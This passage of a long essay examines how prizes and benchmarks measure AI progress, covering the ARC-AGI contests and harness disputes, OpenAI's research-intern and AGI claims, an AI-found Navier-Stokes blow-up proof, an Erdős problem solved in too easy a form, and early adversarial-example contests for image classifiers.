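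ARC-AGI-3, which the organisers launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games instead. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on both how many levels the player finishes and how many actions they take, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

### What an entry may use

The 2026 contest had one track for research papers and two for programs. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the goal of the ARC-AGI-2 track was 85 per cent accuracy on a private set of puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100 per cent on the games, and the offer carries over to the next year if unclaimed.

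Entrants submit their programs to Kaggle, a website for data science contests, which runs them on fixed hardware for a limited time. The programs have no internet access, so they can't query GPT or Claude or send the hidden puzzles to anyone. As with Netflix's quiz and test ratings, the public standings come from one hidden set of puzzles and the final result from another.

The organisers test frontier models, the most capable ones from the large AI companies, separately and without these limits. They use a "semi-private" set of puzzles because they have to send them to the companies' computers.

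To be eligible for an ARC Prize, entrants must publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. They must do so before they see their official private scores, so they have to decide whether to publish without knowing if they will win. MindsAI had the highest score in 2024, 55.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but was not eligible for a prize because it kept its code private.

The rules also let the organisers make more or fewer awards "based on the spirit of the prize". This gives them at least as much discretion as the phrase "practicable and useful" gave the Longitude Commissioners, but entrants know far more about the test in advance than Harrison did.

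### Scores inside and outside the prize

The best eligible entries improved quickly. The 2025 figures below come from the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Contest | Test | Best eligible score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0%, at $0.20 per puzzle |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
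| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% |

Nobody passed 85 per cent in the first two years of the ARC Prize. Four teams did in the results of 4 December 2026, and they shared a $150,000 bonus. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first on ARC-AGI-2. Tufa Labs came second and won the ARC-AGI-3 track, though the $700,000 prize for a perfect score remains unclaimed. The two program tracks drew 8,466 teams, up from 1,455 in 2025.

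Frontier models usually got there first, at greater expense.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | GPT-5.2 with software by the start-up Poetiq | 75%, at under $8 per puzzle |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Frontier models at launch | 0.26% |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
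| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the set-up |

The Poetiq result comes from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), and the spring score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Poetiq's system scored about three times as high as that year's prize winner and cost up to 40 times as much per puzzle, though it was solving public puzzles rather than hidden ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the semi-private set of games, at a total cost of about $19,000. The organisers paid human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts.

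The $700,000 prize no longer means what it did in March, because a frontier model has since scored 100 per cent on the semi-private games. The remaining challenge is to match that score offline, on modest hardware, with code that anyone can use. This still fits the organisers' aim of encouraging open research, but the winner will be catching up with the leading companies rather than overtaking them.

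### Twelve minutes a puzzle

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the computing allowance for ARC-AGI-2 as four L4 graphics processors for twelve hours. The two hidden sets hold 240 puzzles in total, so an entry that attempts them all has an average of twelve minutes on one processor per puzzle. This limit has influenced entrants' methods as much as the puzzles have.

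Program search is one approach that suits ARC. The solver looks for a short program that turns every example input into its output, and it can immediately reject any candidate that fails on one of them. The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 100 basic operations, there are a million possible three-step programs and ten billion five-step ones, so the solver needs good guesses about where to look.

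Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver that relies on such a search and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each, at a cost of $0.000035. Combined with the winning program from 2025, it scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard.

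Training at test time was the breakthrough of the 2024 contest. A neural network normally stops learning before anyone uses it, but this method trains the network again on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. Two or three examples are very little to learn from, so teams make more by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping the colours. Rotations and reflections give each grid eight orientations, so three examples become 24 before any colours are swapped.

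The 2025 winners, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used this method on a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. They had first trained it on large numbers of artificial puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

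By 2026, freely available general models had improved so much that entrants could do well by fitting one within the computing allowance. Frieder's system uses a model with 176 billion parameters, which would take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The four processors have 96 gigabytes between them. Frieder removed some parts of the model, stored others at three bits per parameter, and retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. Several copies then write and test programs for each puzzle, and another process inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 one.

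Frieder concludes that these scores came from many complementary choices rather than any single component. The winning Netflix Prize entries were also huge blends, but an ARC entry has to run within a fixed budget, and methods for fitting a large model onto cheap hardware are useful well beyond coloured grids, whereas artificial puzzles and colour-swapping are not. The entries of 2025 therefore look narrower than those of 2026, although the limits were meant to serve the same purpose in both years.

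### One model, two scores

In July 2026 OpenAI publicly disputed how the organisers had tested its models on ARC-AGI-3. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved a longstanding conjecture in mathematics but was scoring badly on the benchmark's two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

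Under the organisers' standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI turned on two settings that it also offers to customers. One retains the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history so that the model can keep using it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

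The organisers responded in September by testing GPT-6 Astra both ways. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model works through a problem before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When the model kept its memory, it needed hardly any extra reasoning effort. Running the whole set of games cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 under the standard harness. The harness therefore mattered more than the amount of reasoning OpenAI's customers could pay for.

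OpenAI had a good argument. The two settings contain no information about the games, so they don't coach the model, and a test of learning that makes the model forget will understate what it can do. The organisers argue that a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a true AGI ought to manage with it. They now publish both scores.

The choice also affects which model leads. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2 per cent, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8 per cent under that harness and 97.5 per cent with Google DeepMind's own settings. In the terms used for Feynman's prizes, the companies agreed on the measure but not on the test conditions, and Gemini's score differed by almost 48 percentage points between the two conditions.

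### General ability or practice at the format

By March 2026, The Decoder considered the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark effectively saturated, largely because developers had built elaborate software around the models. Poetiq, for instance, adjusted its instructions to GPT-5.2 and the code that managed the model's attempts. On this view, a high score partly measures the developers' ingenuity.

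There is some evidence for this. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 in 2025, its reasoning used ARC's standard colour numbering, which was not in the prompt, so its training data probably included plenty of ARC material. Vakde says that every concept in the ARC evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, which helps to explain how a network trained on nothing else can do fairly well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system with software its developers designed for such games. It scored 100 per cent on the public games in July 2026, five weeks before GPT-6 Astra came close to that score on the hidden set.

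GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to dismiss, because the games were hidden and OpenAI's settings were general-purpose. At maximum effort with these settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The organisers had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions on each level as that baseline. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan, which is much closer to what Chollet hoped to see than a search through every move.

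But Chollet's idea of efficiency also depends on earlier practice, and the score counts only Astra's actions during the test, not any similar games OpenAI may have used in training. A person who has never seen the games and a model that has practised on thousands like them could get the same score. Outsiders cannot correct for that without knowing what was in the training data, so a perfect score is good evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar games of this type but weaker evidence of how efficiently it learns in general.

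The organisers have responded by issuing new versions. They plan to release the next, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas. When they launched ARC-AGI-3, they warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In September they declined to call Astra an AGI because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. They also admitted that they had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even once the systems could win.

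This resembles DARPA's practice of rewriting its target between races, but it makes the opening scores easy to misread. ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version with the comparison "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The organisers had designed the games around what AI systems could not yet do, so a low score was almost guaranteed. The score was a poor guide to how long the gap would last, which was just over five months.

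### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two goals in a livestream in October 2025. He called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. The researcher due in 2028 would work "under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend).

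The intern goal had a deadline and a rough measure, but no test conditions and no threshold, such as the share of tasks the system had to complete. OpenAI itself judged whether the goal had been met. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the results.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its staff used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agents' time for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the first figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

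OpenAI's figures on success are more relevant. From January to July, agents completed a growing share of the tasks that researchers gave them, across several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier graded the tasks, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI did not say how much direction is too much, so this rate, like almost any other, is consistent with working "under human direction". The figure also covers only tasks of about a day, whereas the definition includes tasks of a few days.

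The claim may still be true. OpenAI was fairly open about the weaknesses of its measurements, and it reported that agents still did very little high-level planning. But nobody can say what result would have counted as a failure. In October 2025 the company could have set aside research tasks, stated a pass mark and a maximum number of interventions, and asked outsiders to do the scoring. It can still do this for the 2028 goal, where it matters more because "further progress" is even harder to grade than a finished task.

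### A contract that depended on AGI

Between 2019 and 2026, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a term in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main investor, that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

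The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls this neither concrete nor easy to observe. It raises the question of whether anyone could measure a system's performance at most work before businesses used the system. The two companies' interests also conflicted, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold. According to The Information, as quoted by Willison, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was easier to measure than general intelligence but a poor approximation to it. A system could outperform people at most work and still fail the test because competitors had driven down the price. Because the reported condition was the ability to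 make the profit, rather than actually making it, lawyers could still have argued over a forecast.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The panel would have had to apply a phrase that nobody had turned into a measurement, much as the Longitude Commissioners did. The companies also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first.

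Six months later the companies removed the trigger. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published in April, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take this to mean that the clause no longer applies. In effect, the companies replaced a capability target with dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check.

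On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", after saying that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. The same day, the ARC Prize organisers published the model's score of 99.9 per cent and said they were not claiming that it was AGI.

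## The Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize: a solution by the less expected of the permitted routes

Five days after Brockman's briefing, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. This target was much more exact, since the official description lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. OpenAI's agents proved two, but many specialists cared more about a question that those two leave open.

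### Speeds that run away

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the current copy of the official description he wrote in 2000, gives them in a form equivalent to

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure and ν its viscosity, or internal friction. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as the flow carries it along. The right-hand side is the sum of friction, pressure and any external force *f*, such as gravity. The condition div *u* = 0 means that the fluid is incompressible.

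The term (u·∇)u multiplies the velocity by its own variation in space, so a fast, uneven flow can speed itself up, while viscosity smooths the flow out. Blow-up means the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. This can't happen in a real fluid, so the equations would no longer describe a real fluid where a blow-up occurred.

A toy equation for a single number *v* shows the contest between the two effects:

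d*v*/d*t* = *v*² − *v* + *f*.

The *v*² term stands for self-amplification and −*v* for friction. With no force, a *v* that starts between 0 and 1 dies away, while one that starts above 1 becomes infinite in a finite time. Real fluids are far more complicated, but mathematicians know that a flow that starts slowly enough stays smooth for ever, so the open question was about flows that start fast.

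### Four statements, any one of which wins

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever |
| B | A box that repeats in all directions | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force the solver chooses | Some starting flow and force lead to breakdown |
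| D | A box that repeats in all directions | Any smooth force the solver chooses | The same |

"Smooth" means that the force has derivatives of every order. It must also fade quickly over time and, in statement C, at great distances. Fefferman explains that he offered four options "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Solvers can ignore external forces when trying to prove that flows stay smooth, and can use one when trying to show that a flow can break down.

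A and C could both be true. A covers only the case with no force, so a breakdown that depends on a force would prove C but leave A open. A breakdown with no force would disprove A and also prove C, since zero counts as a smooth force.

Few people seem to have worried about this. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts left the force out when they wrote down the problem because they assumed it would not affect whether the equations blew up. People also tended to expect A. In an informal summary from 2005, the Clay Mathematics Institute asked readers only to show that the equations have a unique solution. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes" (a point where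 the flow blows up).

### The people who kept the force

Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa took seriously the option of using a force to produce blowup. Their method builds an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combines them into a flow that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), a paper on flow through porous material, reports that they and Fan Zheng later extended the method to a version of Navier-Stokes with weakened viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the total force was not smooth, so none of this work could satisfy C.

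Without the smoothness condition, C would be almost trivial, because one could write down a flow that blows up and then calculate the external force that makes the equations balance. In the toy equation, *v* = 1/(1 − *t*) becomes infinite at *t* = 1, but the force it needs is also 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at the same time. With *v* = 1/(1 − *t*) + ½ instead, the terms that grow without limit cancel, and the force is constant at ¼. Proving C means finding a cancellation like this for an entire fluid, and for every derivative of the force as well.

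Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, took up the Madrid programme about a year before OpenAI's announcement. In August 2026, with extensive help from AI models, they proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) acknowledges that the company began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI says it tried every open Millennium problem, and gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others.

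Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI concentrated on forcing only after learning of the pair's progress. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told Scientific American that his team had not used the pair's prompts or proofs (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). OpenAI concedes that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. But the idea was already in print, and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted efforts relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom the historical section of OpenAI's paper does not mention.

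For 25 years the prize offered a million dollars for a proof that solutions can break down under an external force, but it led very few specialists to look for one. They preferred the question that interested them to the easiest one that would win the prize. OpenAI had the resources to try all four statements at once, and a solver who does that will tend to succeed first on the weakest one.

### Eighty-eight hours

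OpenAI also set its agents some easier problems, including the Euler equations without any external force. Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that solutions to these equations can blow up. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler result to work from. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

They had a proof of C and D on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, several times the prize.

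Under the prize rules, the Euler result earns nothing. Fefferman called the Euler versions of his four statements "very important" but noted that they were not on the institute's list. The agents solved the Euler problem without an external force, but their solution to the listed Navier-Stokes problem used one.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that starts at rest and develops a vortex. Fluid spirals towards the axis and escapes along it, while the core shrinks and speeds up. The core changes as follows, where τ is the time left before the blow-up and *h* is a fixed positive number below 1/100.

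| Property of the core | Proportional to | When the time left falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | 10 times smaller |
| Height | τ^(1/2 − *h*) | Slightly less than 10 times smaller |
| Speed around and along the axis | τ^(−1/2 − *h*) | Slightly more than 10 times faster |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2 − 3*h*) | About 9 times smaller |

Although the speed rises, the energy falls because the core contains less and less fluid. This matters because the official description requires the energy to stay bounded.

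The hardest part is the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside. The flows don't match there, and an external force that made up the difference would become infinite. The proof therefore adds ripples. An exponentially small external push starts each ripple, which then grows by drawing energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers. The ripples carry momentum to where the vortex lacks it, which cancels the infinite part of the mismatch, much as the extra half does in the toy equation. The remaining force is smooth up to and including the moment of blow-up.

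### A loophole or a listed option

Howlett (2026) argued in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the model had found a loophole in how the question was framed. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that OpenAI had settled the institute's problem but that "the most important problem is unsolved". Silvestre is right about the mathematics, since the proof leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an external force.

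The article goes further and reports that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force. It relies on *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026), which proves something narrower. The result matters because if the force could stop shortly before the blow-up, the flow at that moment would be a smooth starting flow that blows up with no force, and statement A would be false. In the toy equation, the force can stop as soon as *v* passes 1.

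Constantin and colleagues showed that the force cannot be zero near the point of blow-up in any flow that shares two features with OpenAI's. The first is a set of limits on how fast the flow, averaged around the axis, can grow and vary. The second is a core that is perfectly symmetrical about the axis. The force in such a flow also cannot be analytic. A function is analytic if its values in any small region determine it everywhere, as with a sine wave.

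A zero force is analytic, and an analytic force makes the velocity analytic in space too. The core's perfect symmetry would then have to extend outwards, which would rule out the ripples because they are not symmetrical. The paper proves that the remaining symmetrical flow stays finite, so OpenAI's construction depends on its force. But the theorem does not cover a flow whose core is only nearly symmetrical, so "never" is too strong.

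Whether the force is contrived is partly a matter of taste. Córdoba points out that every known fluid is under some external force, but gravity, the usual example, couldn't have caused the breakdown, because pressure balances it in a fluid of constant density with no surface. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) examines how common the forces that cause breakdown are, and constructs them by inserting a tiny copy of OpenAI's vortex into an ordinary flow. It shows that there is such a force arbitrarily close to any smooth force if the distance between forces is measured loosely enough, but this fails under stricter measures. The looser result doesn't imply that such forces are likely in nature. Similarly, there are fractions arbitrarily close to any number, but a number picked at random is almost never a fraction.

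The best defence of the result is that statement C explicitly allows an external force within sensible limits, and OpenAI's proof stays within them. The force remains finite while the fluid's speed does not. Fefferman has also explained that he prefers versions of the problem without walls because, without a boundary, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". OpenAI's vortex meets that standard fairly well, because the fluid's own motion amplifies the ripples, though the external force has to keep starting new ones.

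Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. This was not gaming as defined for Feynman's prizes, because that requires a route that the target's author would not have accepted. It is closer to Harpy's use of the artificial syntax that ARPA had allowed. In both cases, the people who wrote the target made a deliberate concession that helped more than they probably expected. If Fefferman had wanted to accept only an unforced breakdown, he could have set *f* to zero in C and D, as he did in A and B.

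### Two years and general acceptance

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which date from 2018, require a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute approves on expert advice. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians, before the institute may appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine it. Because OpenAI announced its proof in September 2026, nobody can receive the prize before September 2028.

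The institute has sole discretion at every stage and need not explain its decision, so it has more freedom than the Commissioners had under the Longitude Act's "practicable and useful" standard. It does not take submissions. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize, but the institute decides who deserves it. Its rules let it include people whose earlier published insights were crucial, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could share an award for a proof they didn't write.

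The prize rules have a provision for almost exactly the complaint about OpenAI's proof, that the force is a technicality, but it doesn't apply to Navier-Stokes. If someone finds a counterexample to one of the other conjectures, but the problem survives once mathematicians reword it or rule out a special case, the institute may pay a small sum from other funds and keep the million dollars on offer. For Navier-Stokes and P versus NP, an answer in either direction goes through the standard evaluation for the full prize.

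The Clay Mathematics Institute has since emphasized human understanding. Three days after the announcement, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed news that the problem had "apparently been settled" and hoped for "waves of new human understanding", without objecting to the force. In November, Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, looked ahead to "the required state of rigorous human understanding".

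Fefferman's description requires a proof, and neither it nor the rules list understanding as a condition. The institute links understanding to a proof's acceptance. It acknowledges that formal verification was far less developed when it devised the rules, but maintains that their principles, which it describes as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold.

The Clay Mathematics Institute wants a proof because, according to its page *Navier-Stokes Equation*, a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". That was a safe assumption when people wrote all the proofs, because at least the author usually understood the argument. Lean can now provide certainty without understanding. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof of his and Alpöge's Euler result "the most horrendous I have ever read", although it was correct. Goodhart's law applies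 here too, because a proof was a good sign of understanding until machines could produce one without it.

The institute is therefore choosing a strict reading of an old clause after the entry has arrived. This is milder than Harrison's treatment, because the requirement of general acceptance was public long before OpenAI started, and the rules list what counts as evidence of it, such as independent publications and conferences. Future solvers would still benefit from knowing whether mathematicians' acceptance of a computer-checked proof is enough if few of them can follow it.

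In this case people are catching up with the proof fairly fast. Within weeks, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote the construction of the vortex more readably, with a new and simpler model of how its core works. They claimed no original contribution. A companion paper covered the ripples, and in November they published *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which simplifies both parts but is still well over a hundred pages long. If the institute's purpose is human understanding, much of the work towards it is coming from mathematicians who are explaining an existing proof.

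### The powers that Erdős may not have meant

A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement someone typed in. As Quanta Magazine notes, people still have to check that this statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Fefferman chose his wording deliberately, but other problems contain slips. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems in his papers, and an AI system solved number 124 in a form that was probably too easy.

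Erdős posed a problem about the powers of a few whole numbers, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. When 1 is subtracted from each number, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1, and here ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. Each number has its own list of powers: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 1, 7, 49 and so on. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once.

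In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, and it returned a proof in Lean that the answer is yes. The argument is short. For any entry *x*, the powers of a number *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so the smaller entries across all the lists add up to at least *x* − 1. For *x* = 9, for instance, they are 1, 3, 1, 4, 1 and 7, which add up to 17. Brown's criterion, a known result, then guarantees that one can make every whole number.

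The proof depends on the 1 at the start of each list. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has closely followed AI work on these problems, pointed out that Erdős had posed the question in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. The third, written with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Winnie Li, removes the 1s, along with as many of the next powers as one likes, and requires that the starting numbers have no common factor. With just the 1s removed, one cannot make 5 or 6 from the powers of 3, 4 and 7, and the short argument fails because the guaranteed total drops by one for each list. Aristotle's proof does not address the much harder question of whether one can still make every sufficiently large number.

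Aristotle had answered the question as worded in two of the papers, and nobody had noticed before that this version was easy. The website that catalogues Erdős's problems describes his wording as ambiguous about the 1s. Erdős died in 1996, so he can't be asked whether he is happy with the solution, as Quanta asked Fefferman.

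## AI safety and security prizes: what they measured and what they left out

An AI system that has passed every test so far can still fail the next one, so a sponsor who wants safer AI has to pay for a measurable substitute for safety. Since 2017, sponsors have offered money for resisting a fixed type of attack, finding tasks on which larger models do worse, making proposals that reviewers cannot immediately refute, and finding flaws that organisers had hidden in software.

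### Eight steps of brightness

In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Such a photograph is an adversarial example, an input designed to cause a mistake. To compare defences, researchers needed a rule about how much an attacker could change, and the usual rule limits the change to each pixel separately.

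A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under a common limit, written 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each number by at most 8, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 of these numbers, so tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the classifier. The score is the percentage of photographs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack program has made the most damaging changes it can find within the limit.

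In 2017 the machine-learning conference NIPS held a contest in which entrants altered images to fool classifiers, with a limit on how much they could change each image. The limit makes such a contest easier to run. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after changes this small, so the original label remains right and nobody has to look at the altered picture.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that the usual rules, which limit an attacker to changes nobody would notice, matched few real threats. They found that well over fifty papers on defences followed these rules, but they found no compelling example of a real product or service that an attacker could harm only by making such changes. Papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a driverless car. But somebody who wanted to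 cause a crash could knock the sign over, and a driverless car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes some pixel values by 255 along the edge of a black shape on a white background. The score is also less reliable than it looks, because an attack program searching for a harmful change can miss one that exists. Gilmer and colleagues noted that other researchers had already shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than reported. They accepted that there might be good reasons to study tiny changes, but did not accept that the results made anyone more secure.

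### A bird, a bicycle and ninety days

Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on the changes attackers could make. Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain worked on both papers. A defender would submit a model that labelled pictures "bird" or "bicycle", or abstained when unsure. Attackers could see all the code and submit any picture, as long as every human judge agreed that it plainly showed a bird or a bicycle. A single confident mistake would break the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize fund, the size of which the organisers had not yet decided.

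The rules guarded against some obvious ways of gaming the target. A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the organisers let models abstain on at most 20 per cent of a private set of ordinary pictures and required them to label the rest correctly. A new defence also had to withstand every picture that attackers had submitted against earlier defences.

The organisers wanted a model that never makes a confident mistake, but the prize required only 90 days without a known one. Suppose a defence has a flaw, and the attackers together have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each week. The defence survives 13 weeks with probability 0.9¹³, or about 25 per cent. If the attackers try harder and the weekly chance rises to 30 per cent, the probability of survival falls to about 1 per cent. The same model's chance of winning therefore depended on how much effort people put into attacking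 it. The organisers planned to spend the other half of the fund on attackers, which would have helped by encouraging more attacks.

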